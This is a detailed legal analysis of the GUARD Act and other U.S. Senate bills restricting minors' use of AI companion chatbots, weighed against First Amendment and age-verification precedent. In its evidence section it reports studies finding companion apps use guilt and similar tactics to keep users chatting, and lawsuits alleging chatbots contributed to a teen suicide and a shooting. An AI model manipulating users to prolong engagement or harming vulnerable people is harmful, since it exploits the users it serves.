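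The childproof-cap comparison also fits the GUARD Act poorly because the bill requires age checks only for chatbots that talk in a certain way. Even if an age check is a design feature, a court would have to examine what a chatbot says to decide whether it should have had one.

No appeals court reviewed Conway's doubts. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. FIRE, CDT and EFF had urged her to allow an early appeal. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's lawsuit and those of other families, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI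 agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

### Whether a simulated relationship is conduct

Supporters of the bill could accept that chatbot output is usually speech but argue that simulating a relationship is conduct by the company. The committee's definition of a companion applies whether the user and the chatbot discuss chess, religion or a divorce. On this view, Congress would be regulating a commercial practice that makes lonely people dependent.

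However, the practice consists almost entirely of words. In *Otto v. City of Boca Raton* (2020), a federal appeals court struck down local bans on therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation. The local governments argued that they were regulating conduct, but the court disagreed because the treatment consisted of talking. That court's rulings bind federal judges in Florida, including Conway. A companion chatbot is not a therapist, but it would be odd to treat a conversation as speech when a licensed professional conducts it and as conduct when a chatbot does.

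The conduct argument would be stronger for features that don't depend on what the chatbot says, such as notifications that remind users to return to the app or rewards for talking every day. The GUARD Act doesn't mention these, and the features it uses to define a companion appear mainly in the conversation.

Barthold, writing about the bill as introduced, would ask for proof of age only when a prompt would produce material that minors have no right to see. Most conversations would need no age check, but users would be asked for an ID just after typing the request they would least want linked to their name.

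### Rulings since *Garcia*

Several related court cases give only indirect guidance on companion chatbots. *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment*, an analysis by the law firm Davis+Gilbert, contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech.

In July 2026 Google failed to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements its AI made, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Defamation law applies to statements, so suits like this one treat AI output as able to communicate something. A court that allowed such suits would have some trouble explaining why the statements were not speech. But calling them speech would not make them protected, because the First Amendment gives defamation only limited protection.

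In a ruling the next month that favored regulation, a federal judge called minors' personalized social media feeds a "mirror" of their own interests and not free speech, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the court protected a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.

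A companion that adapts to its user can also be compared to a mirror, but unlike a feed, which arranges existing posts, it produces new sentences. If those sentences merely reflect the user, that is a reason to treat them as partly the user's own expression, as CDT and EFF do.

In September a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the ban on First Amendment grounds, but the judge found that the balance of harms strongly favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. That reasoning doesn't depend on whether AI output is speech. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University has also raised the question in a suit against OpenAI. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and argues that the First Amendment does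 not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

An adult challenging the GUARD Act's age check would be in a better position than the companies in the injury cases, which are invoking the First Amendment to avoid paying for harm that has allegedly already happened. The adult would not be accused of harming anyone and would be asking to read and write without first showing an ID. The adult's claim that talking with a companion chatbot is protected speech seems more likely than not to succeed, though no binding precedent settles it.

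### What chatbots could not say

Coleman and Brown also object to the bill's criminal offenses, but both quote wording the committee had already removed. Coleman objects that the bill punishes chatbots that "encourage" or "promote" certain kinds of speech. Under the introduced text, a company committed an offense if it knew or recklessly disregarded that its chatbot "encourages, promotes, or coerces" suicide, self-injury or imminent physical or sexual violence. An essay in favor of assisted dying might "promote" suicide. A boxing coach's advice might encourage physical violence, because the text didn't require the violence to be unlawful.

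The committee text covers a chatbot that "solicits, induces, or coerces minors" to kill or injure themselves, or to commit homicide or imminent unlawful violence. The assisted-dying essay should now fall outside that text, since it argues for a policy and does not urge a particular reader to die.

The difference could decide a constitutional challenge. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), which involved a nurse who had urged people he met online to kill themselves, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could not punish him for "encouraging" or "advising" suicide but could punish him for assisting it, even with words alone. Soliciting falls between encouraging and assisting, and a law that protects only minors has a better justification than one that covers adults. Barthold, who opposes most regulation of chatbots, is "completely open" to a state forbidding them from trying to persuade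 a minor to commit suicide.

The offense still has a weakness, because solicitation normally requires a person who intends the result, and a chatbot has no intentions in the sense criminal law recognizes. The committee text requires only that the company knew or recklessly disregarded what its chatbot was doing, so a court could convict a company even if no one wanted the child to come to harm.

Coleman also predicts that companies will filter more speech than the bill targets, because they cannot control every output. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that made booksellers liable for obscene books even if they didn't know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only books they had inspected. The GUARD Act requires knowledge or recklessness, which answers much of this objection.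 But unlike a bookseller, who can find out what a book contains, a chatbot company knows in advance that its model will occasionally do something it was trained not to do. The bill doesn't specify how rare such failures must be before a company stops being reckless.

Brown argues that a chatbot could make its maker liable by talking with teenagers about contraception, safe sex or sexual orientation, since this might "pose a risk" of getting them to talk about sex acts. That was a fair criticism of the bill as introduced, but the committee's narrower offense covers descriptions of sex only if they are erotic. An explanation of how to use a condom describes sex without being erotic, and an answer about sexual orientation need not describe any sex act.

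Fiction is a harder case. If a 17-year-old studying a novel asks a chatbot to write a love scene in the same style, the result could be erotic without being obscene for minors. Work with serious literary or scientific value for minors isn't obscene for them, but the offense has no exception for such work. A cautious company might also avoid the whole subject, as Brown fears, even though the committee text allows it to teach the facts.

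### The required notices

Both critics also object that the bill would make chatbots deliver government messages. Users would see one notice that the chatbot is an AI system and another that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services and that they should consult a licensed professional for such advice. Under the committee text, only the second notice has to reappear during a conversation, "at reasonably regular intervals".

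The usual reply is that courts are lenient in reviewing requirements that businesses disclose facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer who advertised "no recovery, no legal fees" to mention that clients who lost might still owe costs. The government may require commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial if they help prevent deception and are not unduly burdensome.

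The AI notice has a good chance of passing that test. Barthold concedes that the notice is factual and uncontroversial, though he calls repeating it in every chat "infantilizing overkill." He also argues that the lenient test applies only to advertising and other commercial transactions, and that a chatbot's answers are no more commercial than a newspaper column that subscribers pay to read. Judges disagree about whether the test is limited in this way.

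The notice about professional services is more vulnerable. Its first half may sometimes be untrue, since a bank's general-purpose assistant that can move money between accounts arguably does provide a financial service but would have to say it doesn't. Its second half is advice, which is harder to defend as a plain fact. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California rule that made unlicensed pregnancy centers disclose that they had no medical license. The statement was true, but the Court found that the state had not shown that people were being misled and that the rule was too burdensome.

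The bill's ban on false claims is easier to defend than either notice. Even Barthold would let a state prohibit chatbots from falsely claiming a license. Brown objects to the word "indirectly" because the bill forbids a chatbot to represent, even indirectly, that it is a licensed professional, and officials might apply this to confident medical advice. Role-play raises a similar problem, because the bill has no exception for a user who knows that the doctor is fictional. Character.AI had characters labeled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", which Goldman regards as closer to gameplay than to the marketing of licensed services.

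The committee added a severability clause, so the age check could remain in force if a court struck down a notice requirement or one of the offenses.

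## Minors' rights and parents' choice

Whether minors have a right to use AI companions also matters to adults. If the government may bar minors from using them, it can defend the age check as a way to enforce a valid ban. Otherwise, adults would have to prove their age to help enforce an unconstitutional ban. The age check for pornography sites that the Supreme Court upheld in *Paxton* enforced a restriction that states already had the power to impose on children. Two older decisions show how far that power extends.

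### What the state may keep from minors

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Long Island shop owner who had sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy. Adults could lawfully buy the magazines, but New York made it a crime to sell such material to anyone under 17. The Court ruled that New York could treat the magazines as obscene for minors, so the First Amendment did not protect the sale. The state therefore needed only a rational basis, not scientific proof, for believing that the magazines were harmful. The Court also noted that parents could still buy the magazines for their children.

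California tried to extend this reasoning to violence. A 2005 law barred shops from selling or renting certain violent video games to minors, using tests modeled on those for obscenity. The Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that a state cannot create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children. He added that the country has no tradition of shielding children from violent stories, pointing to the violence in *Grimm's Fairy Tales*.

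California's law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and the majority found the state's evidence too weak because it did not prove that violent games directly cause aggression. The psychological studies California relied on showed at most a correlation between the games and small increases in aggression, and one of the researchers had found similar effects from cartoons.

California also argued that the law helped parents. Scalia answered that the industry's age ratings already gave parents most of that help, and that some parents did not mind the games. For those families, the law enforced only "what the State thinks parents ought to want".

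### Whether a companion is like a video game

*Ginsberg* strongly supports Congress's power to keep sexual role-play away from a 15-year-old, at least where the material is obscene for minors. The companion ban goes much further, because it bars minors from discussing anything with a chatbot that counts as a companion, including algebra or a grandparent's death.

Andy Jung, a lawyer at TechFreedom, argues in Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* that banning minors from chatbots cuts them off from ideas and information they have a First Amendment right to receive. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology, lists some of the uses at stake in the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD* (2026): an encouraging math tutor, a program for practicing spoken Spanish and a creative-writing coach.

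Both were describing the bill as introduced, which was broader than the committee text. Under the committee text, a Spanish program that corrects a student's verbs is probably not a companion, though it might become one if the student practiced with the same affectionate character every day. Minors could also keep using ordinary assistants, so they could still get information on any subject. They would lose one way of discussing those subjects, and the chance to write fiction with an invented character. That is still a loss of expression, though a smaller one than Jung describes. A teenager who writes half of a role-play also contributes more of the words than someone playing a video game.

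Supporters of the bill can reply that the danger comes from simulated attachment, whatever the topic. On this view, a chatbot that explains algebra while playing a devoted boyfriend is dangerous because it simulates affection.

This explains the ban's purpose but may not help in court, because judges would have to look at what a chatbot says to decide whether it is simulating affection. *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition*, from the libertarian think tank CEI, quotes Barthold's argument that this makes companion bans content-based. He thinks legislators fear that these conversations are "too intimate, too manipulative, or too persuasive" for minors. He doubts that the state has a compelling interest in limiting minors to speech that legislators consider emotionally safe.

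Supporters could also argue that a companion is unlike a book or game because it talks back. California made a similar argument about games, which the *Brown* majority rejected. Scalia wrote that readers had been choosing how stories continue since at least 1969, when a choose-your-own-adventure book appeared, and that all good literature draws its readers in. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He warned against assuming that a new technology is just like an older one, and thought that playing a very realistic game might differ greatly from reading.

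The majority in *Brown* relied on the video game industry's ratings, which work because somebody can examine a finished game before a parent buys it. Nobody can rate an AI companion's conversation in advance, because it does not exist until the child starts typing. A companion also adapts to one child and may remember what that child has confided. These differences make it harder for parents to know what they are allowing, which strengthens the case for some kind of regulation. But they don't clearly take the conversation outside the First Amendment, which also protects talk between people who know each other well.

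### What is known about minors' use

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in the spring of 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. It found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. But the group counted assistants such as ChatGPT if teenagers used them as companions, so many of these teenagers may never have used an app like Character.AI.

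Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers in the fall of 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). Only 16 percent had used a chatbot for casual conversation, and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

The two similar figures the sponsors gave at the bill's launch can be compared with these surveys. Hawley's figure for children's use of AI products resembles the Common Sense result, though that survey covered only teenagers and counted anyone who had tried a companion once. Murphy's figure for teenagers who substitute chatbots for friendship is far higher than anything in either survey. In the Common Sense survey, about a third of teenagers had used companions for any social purpose, including practicing conversation, and 80 percent of users spent more time with their real friends than with companions.

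ITIF claims that most young people use companions as a tool and don't confuse them with a friend. The Common Sense survey partly supports this, since 46 percent of users saw companions mainly as tools or programs. ITIF also argues that companions can benefit minors by acting as therapists, tutors or coaches in a setting with less pressure than real life.

Some teenagers report benefits. In the Common Sense survey, 39 percent of users had used social skills in real situations after practicing them with a companion. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain et al., 2025) surveyed 1,058 people aged 12 to 21. About 13 percent had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, and 93 percent of those had found the advice helpful. But people can find bad advice helpful, and the researchers could not check what the chatbots had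 told respondents. The survey also covered AI chatbots in general, so many of the helpful conversations may have been with assistants that minors could still use under the committee text.

The evidence of harm includes individual cases such as Sewell Setzer's. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on another, a Colorado girl named Juliana who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Such cases show how serious the harm may be, but not how often chatbots contribute to a suicide or whether a particular child would have lived without using one.

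Tests of the products provide more systematic evidence. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), Brewster and colleagues posed as teenagers in crisis and tested 25 chatbots with scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. General assistants responded appropriately about 83 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for companions. This supports the committee's decision to treat companions differently from other chatbots, but it could equally support a rule requiring companions to handle a crisis properly.

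In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that more than a third of popular companion apps' replies to a user's goodbye used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In experiments with adults, such replies kept people chatting longer. These results fit the committee's finding on manipulation, though they too suggest the narrower remedy of forbidding the tactics.

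It is much harder to show that companions make young people lonelier or more distressed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 adults to different ways of using ChatGPT. Those who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have talked to it more. The trial included no minors.

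Barkley adds that the products are changing quickly. On KORA, a child-safety benchmark he cites, ChatGPT 4o (May 2024) scored 37 percent and ChatGPT 5.4 (March 2026) scored 71 percent. Legislators responding to a death may therefore be regulating a model that no longer exists. But both models are general assistants, and Brewster and colleagues' results suggest that progress in assistants does not necessarily carry over to companions.

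There is fairly good evidence that AI companions can behave dangerously toward minors, but the evidence that they cause widespread harm is weaker, closer to what California offered in *Brown*. The possible harm is much graver, though, than the small rise in aggression at issue in that case.

### Why parents could not consent

The committee text's ban on AI companions applies to every minor, whether seven or 17, even if a parent approves or sits beside the child. ITIF objects that parents could not register an account for their child, and that a ban on all minors ignores differences in maturity between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, or between two 16-year-olds. Barkley, a father of three who uses chatbots alongside his children, argues that the bill replaces the judgment of the person who knows the child with a federal mandate.

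The laws in *Ginsberg* and *Brown* both let parents buy the restricted material for their children. The Supreme Court counted this in New York's favor in *Ginsberg*, but California still lost in *Brown*.

Parents might get around the GUARD Act in a similar way. A company must exclude a user when the age check "determines that an individual is a minor", and the bill sets no penalty for a parent who passes the check and hands over the phone. But the company would then treat the child as an adult, and might offer erotic role-play or leave out protections meant for younger users. If it realized a child was using the account, it could also be prosecuted under the bill for what its chatbot told that child. Families could not open a supervised account under the child's real age.

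The sponsors have not directly explained why a parent's consent should make no difference. They have mostly argued that companies can't be trusted "to have a conscience", as Blumenthal said at the markup, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. McQue gives this argument some support, reporting that technology companies were helping to write state chatbot laws while trying to exempt some of their main products. Distrust of the companies is a good reason not to let them decide what is safe for children, but it doesn't by itself show that parents should not decide.

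Supporters could also argue that parents may not understand what they are agreeing to, because a companion chatbot can give good responses for weeks and then a terrible one to a child in crisis. They could add that the law sometimes protects children from choices their parents approve. In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a woman who had let her nine-year-old niece sell religious magazines on the street, although she was the girl's guardian and both considered the work a religious duty.

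*Prince* was a child-labor case, however, and *Brown* gave states less power to restrict what children may read or play. Even Justice Clarence Thomas, who would have upheld California's law, based his dissent on parents' authority, arguing that the First Amendment gives nobody a right to speak to minors without going through their parents. That view would support a law requiring parental consent much better than it supports the GUARD Act, which applies even when parents have consented.

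Critics of the ban also argue that children need to learn about AI. Jung quotes California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a state ban in October 2025 because "it is imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems". This argument is stronger against a ban on chatbots generally than against a ban on companions, since a student can learn to use AI without using a companion.

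### Federal bills that leave companions open to minors

Three other Senate bills would let minors keep using at least some AI companions. The CHATBOT Act would give parents the most control, while the other two would mainly regulate how chatbots behave.

| | CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz | John Curtis and Adam Schiff | Jon Husted and Andy Kim |
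| Chatbots covered | Services whose main function is a chatbot, except educational and narrow-purpose ones | Most chatbots, except narrow-purpose ones | Educational and companion chatbots |
| Main rule for minors | Under 13, a family account; from 13 to 17, a parent's consent | Safer design, limits on content and annual audits | Limits that depend on the chatbot's purpose |
| What adults must do | Nothing | Pass an age estimate, or use the child version | Open an account and give a birth date |
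| Status | Approved in committee in August 2026 | In committee as of August 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |

### The CHATBOT Act and EFF's objections

As introduced in April, the U.S. Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would require companies to set up a family account for any user they know is under 13. The parent could limit the child's time on the chatbot, turn off notifications and rewards, decide how long the chatbot may remember what the child tells it, and read "a full record" of the conversations. Teenagers would need a parent's consent to open an account, and the company would have to offer the parent a family account. If the parent declined the family account, the teenager's account would stay on the most protective settings.

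The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously, apparently on August 5. *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) gives that date for the committee's vote on the Kids Online Safety Act. Under the bill, companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene content or materially assisting suicide, according to the committee's release, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

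ITIF calls the CHATBOT Act flawed but praises its emphasis on parents. EFF opposes the CHATBOT Act and also criticizes the GUARD Act for limiting parental choice. Writing for EFF, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would be prescribing a "highly invasive" way to supervise teenagers. He objects that the bill extends to 17-year-olds a parental permission model that the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies only to children under 13. No federal law requires a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book or search Google, and he sees no reason to require it for asking an AI assistant the same question.

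Mullin also warns that the stored conversations would attract hackers and could be exposed in family disputes. He calls the record "permanent", but the bill doesn't specify how long a company must keep conversations. Still, a parent can't read a full record unless the company stores one. Parental access could matter a great deal to a teenager who asks a chatbot about abuse at home, because the parent reading the conversation might be the abuser.

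His remaining objection resembles EFF's criticism of the KIDS Act. The CHATBOT Act expressly does not require companies to verify ages or collect new information about users' ages, but its duties apply when a company "knows" a user is a minor, which includes knowledge "fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances". EFF expects companies to demand IDs or face scans to avoid liability. Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* goes further, stating that adults "would be required" to surrender identifying information, although the introduced bill contains no such requirement.

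EFF's prediction is more plausible, though the bill could also give companies a reason to collect less information about their users. A company that collects little has less data from which anyone could infer users' ages, and the bill protects its choice not to collect more. Claiming ignorance would be harder for a company that already estimates users' ages. Parents are the most likely to lose privacy, because they would have to show that they are adults responsible for the teenager. The bill bars the government from interpreting it as requiring an ID for this, but companies could still choose to ask for one.

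The CHATBOT Act also has a problem under *Brown*, despite its support for parents. Writing for the majority in response to Thomas, Scalia criticized laws that forbid children to hear something without a parent's prior consent because they "impose governmental authority, subject only to a parental veto". Under the CHATBOT Act, a 16-year-old whose parents had never thought about chatbots would lose access by default. A parent could restore it, though, which the GUARD Act doesn't allow for companion chatbots.

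The bill covers only services whose "primary function" is a chatbot, so it might miss a companion chatbot inside a social media app. It also exempts educational products, which would include most of the tutors and language programs on Barkley's list.

### Regulating how chatbots behave

Under the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), companies would have to treat every user as a child until an age-estimation tool, or a signal from a phone or app store, indicated that the user was an adult. An adult who refused to prove their age could keep using the chatbot anonymously but would get the children's version, whereas the GUARD Act would bar that person from companions entirely. But the SAFE KIDS Act would apply its rule to nearly all general chatbots, so many more adults would face an age estimate. A 20-year-old whom the tool mistook for a minor could get the adult version only if the company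 had "actual knowledge" of the user's age, which might well mean showing an ID.

In the children's version, a chatbot could not claim to be conscious, encourage a child to rely mainly on it for emotional support, discourage breaks, or ask for gifts to keep the relationship going. Parents could limit a teenager's time and turn off individual features. They would learn which chatbots their child used and for how long, but the bill does not require companies to show them the conversations. Companies would have to assess risks before release and pay for an independent audit every year. Curtis and Schiff introduced the bill on June 23, according to PolicySoup's *S. 4855 (119th)* (2026).

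Several of these rules address the behavior that worries the GUARD Act's sponsors without banning companions. But the bill also forbids companies from knowingly or recklessly offering children a chatbot that generates content including "graphic violence". This ban looks much like what California tried to do in *Brown*, and it has no exception for a student writing a war story. An anonymous adult using the children's version would face the same restriction.

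The CHAT Act 2.0 would require less from adults than the GUARD Act. Anyone using a covered chatbot would need an account and an "age assurance" that includes their age and birth date. The bill doesn't define that term or require proof, so a typed date may be enough. The 2025 CHAT Act would have required companies to verify users' ages and obtain a parent's verified consent. Under the new version, a minor or a parent would only have to provide a parent's contact details, so a minor could give a friend's details instead.

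The bill divides chatbots into three tiers. Tutoring chatbots face the lightest rules. Companion chatbots must remind minors every hour that they are not human, suggest breaks every 90 minutes and alert a parent if a child expresses suicidal thoughts. They may not remember earlier conversations with a minor, except as needed to comply with the law. Minors may use chatbots meant for therapy or similar support only under a licensed professional's supervision. *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026), from Sen. Jon Husted's office, calls this a "risk-based approach".

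The memory rule is an alternative to a ban. A teenager could still role-play with a character or practice a difficult conversation, but the character would not remember it the next day, which should make a lasting attachment less likely. However, the therapy tier covers any chatbot that people "reasonably" use for "quasi-therapeutic support", and many people use companions that way. If regulators read that phrase broadly, most minors would lose access to companions under this bill too.

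## What courts have decided about online age checks

The Supreme Court has ruled on three laws that used age checks to keep sexual material from children online. It blocked two federal laws, in 1997 and 2004, and upheld a Texas law in 2025. The 2025 decision relied heavily on the material being obscene for minors, which most conversations with AI companions are not. Lower courts have since disagreed about whether its reasoning extends to age checks for social media and app stores.

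### Why the first two laws failed

The Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to knowingly send "indecent" messages to anyone under 18, or to display "patently offensive" sexual material online where minors could see it. Offenders faced up to two years in prison. People had a defense if they had required proof of age, such as a verified credit card or an adult identification number, though the law did not make age checks mandatory.

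The U.S. Supreme Court struck down both bans in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997). The defense was of little use because the trial court had found no effective way to establish the age of people using email, newsgroups or chat rooms. Websites could check ages, but noncommercial sites and some commercial ones could not afford to. People who could not check had to assume that children were present and limit what they said.

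In the majority opinion in *Reno*, Justice John Paul Stevens imagined a chat group with a hundred members. If the sender of an indecent message knew that one member was a minor, sending it would be a crime, so one minor's presence could limit what the 99 adults said to each other. Anyone who disliked the conversation could shut it down by logging on and saying that his 17-year-old was there.

Stevens applied strict scrutiny because the law regulated speech by its content. This required the government to prove that less restrictive measures would not work as well, and it had not done so. The trial court expected software that let parents block sexual sites to become widely available soon. The law was also extremely broad. It might have covered a serious discussion of safe sex, and unlike the New York law in *Ginsberg*, it did not allow parents to let their own children see the material.

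Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, agreed only in part. She saw the law as an attempt to create "adult zones" on the internet and thought a better-drafted law could do this constitutionally. The majority in the Texas case was closer to her view than to Stevens's.

Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which was much narrower. It applied only to people who posted material on the web for profit, and only to material that was obscene for minors, defined as people under 17. The maximum penalty was six months in prison and a $50,000 fine. Websites again had a defense if they had asked for a credit card, a digital certificate or other reasonable proof of age.

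In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to keep the Child Online Protection Act (COPA) blocked, mainly because parents could use filtering software instead. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that filters restrict speech less than age checks do, because adults without children could see lawful material without identifying themselves, and parents could turn the filter off when they wanted to use the computer.

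Kennedy thought filters might also protect children better. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the harmful material came from abroad, where COPA could not reach it, and some minors had their own credit cards. A commission that COPA created scored the methods for effectiveness. Filters on a server got 7.4 and filters on the user's computer 6.5, compared with 5.9 for adult identification systems and 5.5 for credit cards.

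Those scores are fairly close, and Kennedy admitted that filters block some harmless pages and miss some harmful ones. But the government had the burden of proving that filters were less effective than COPA, and pointing out their flaws was not enough.

The Court upheld a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while a lawsuit continues, and sent the case back for trial because the evidence about the internet was five years old. Kennedy said the government might still prove that COPA was the least restrictive option. It failed to do so at trial, and in 2007 a judge permanently blocked the law, which never took effect.

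### The Texas pornography law

Texas passed H.B. 1181 in 2023, with only one legislator voting against it. The law requires a commercial website to verify that visitors are at least 18 if more than one-third of its material is "sexual material harmful to minors". The definition closely follows the legal test for obscenity for minors. Such material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, depict sexual acts or anatomy in a way patently offensive for minors, and lack serious value for them.

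The one-third threshold leaves out most social media sites, because even those that carry a lot of pornography carry far more other material. The law separately exempts search engines. If a site crosses the threshold, it is unclear whether visitors must prove their age to see anything on the site or only the sexual material.

A site can ask for a government ID or use "transactional data", such as records of a job or a mortgage. The Texas attorney general can seek up to $10,000 for each day a site breaks the law, plus up to $250,000 if minors see the material as a result. At least 21 other states had passed similar laws by the time the Supreme Court ruled.

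A pornography industry trade association, several companies and a performer sued. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the age check, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to use filters. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, applied rational-basis review and ruled for the state. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the age check by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), but the majority applied intermediate scrutiny, which neither side had asked for.

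The trial judge had also blocked the law's requirement that sites display health warnings. Nobody appealed that issue to the Supreme Court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*. *Paxton* therefore doesn't settle whether a government can make websites display notices it has written.

### Why the majority called the burden incidental

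Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, began with the states' power under *Ginsberg* to keep minors from material that is obscene for them. He reasoned that a state may use the ordinary means of exercising its powers, and that these include requiring proof of age. Texas requires proof of age to buy alcohol, lottery tickets and fireworks, and to exercise rights such as voting and marrying. Without such a requirement, the shop owner in *Ginsberg* could probably have avoided punishment by claiming he thought his 16-year-old customer was 17.

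Thomas accepted that adults have a right to see this material and that an age check burdens that right. But he concluded that nobody, adult or child, has a right to see it "without first submitting proof of age". In his view, the Texas law directly regulates only viewing it without that proof, so the effect on adults who are willing to prove their age is "incidental", a side effect of regulating something the Constitution does not protect.

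Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws with incidental effects on speech. Thomas's main example was *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), where the Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The government had a reason unrelated to protest for banning the destruction of draft cards, because the cards served as proof of registration.

The majority also worried that strict scrutiny would threaten ordinary ID checks in shops, which nobody had seriously questioned in the nearly six decades since *Ginsberg*. Thomas counted only one speech case in which the Court had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and satisfied it, and that law concerned support for foreign terrorist groups.

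He also rejected the rational-basis test, which Texas wanted, because it would let legislatures disguise attempts to suppress speech as age checks. Even Texas conceded that it could not require adults to prove their age with an affidavit from a biological parent.

*Reno* and *Ashcroft* seemed to support the opposite conclusion, and Thomas had joined the majority in *Ashcroft*. He distinguished both cases by describing the earlier laws as bans. Prosecutors could charge a website under those laws even if it had checked every visitor's age, and the site would have to prove its defense in court, whereas the Texas law requires the state to prove that the site failed to check.

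Thomas added that the internet had changed greatly since *Reno*, when it had about 40 million users worldwide. In 2024, 95 percent of American teenagers had access to a smartphone. This change is a good reason to reconsider how well filters work, but a weaker reason to change the legal test.

The U.S. Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld Texas's age check "even assuming" that filters would protect children equally well or better, because that standard does not require a state to choose the least restrictive method. Texas could also leave out search engines and most social media, since it did not have to solve the whole problem at once. The two sides disagreed about whether the law allowed face scans, which the challengers considered more private, but the majority saw no need to decide. It accepted ID documents and transactional data because sellers of alcohol, gambling sites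 and car-rental firms already used them.

Two of the opinion's footnotes are important for other kinds of speech. In one, Thomas agreed with the dissent that "fully protected speech" gets the same level of scrutiny whether a law bans it or only burdens it. The distinction matters only for speech that is partly unprotected, such as material that is obscene for minors. In the other, he left open the possibility that a burden on merely "indecent" speech, a broader category than material obscene for minors, would still trigger strict scrutiny.

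### The privacy objection and Kagan's dissent

The challengers argued that age checks would scare adults away because of the stigma attached to pornography. Thomas replied that users have to submit their proof only to the website or to a company it hires, and that both have "every incentive to assure users of their privacy". He wrote that pornography has always carried a stigma, and that this has never exempted the industry from valid regulation. He added that some pornographic sites had required proof of age for decades, so the requirement could not be an "insurmountable obstacle".

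The point about incentives looks less convincing after the IDScan breach, since a company that wants to reassure its users may still protect their data poorly. A better answer would have been that the Texas law forbids websites and their contractors to keep identifying information, but Thomas did not mention this.

His point about the history of age checks shows that some people will complete them, but not that few are deterred. In Lin and colleagues' film-clip experiment, most people asked for an ID did not complete the check.

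Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She agreed that children have no right to see the material and that the state has a compelling interest in keeping it from them. She thought the Texas law might pass strict scrutiny, but argued that Texas should have to show that no equally effective method would interfere less with adults.

Kagan took the privacy risk more seriously than Thomas did. Relying on *Denver Area*, the cable television case, she argued that giving a website information about oneself and one's viewing habits differs from showing an ID at the door of a club, because the website's operator might sell the information, be hacked, or receive a subpoena for it. She also considered the cost to websites. The trial court had found that they would spend at least $40,000 for every 100,000 checks, and one major operator had already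 left Texas.

Kagan rejected the comparison with draft cards because the law in *O'Brien* applied to anyone who destroyed one, whatever their reason, while the Texas law applies to websites only because of what they show. She also called the majority's reasoning circular. The majority defined adults' right to see the material as a right to see it after an age check, and then found that the age check did not directly burden that right.

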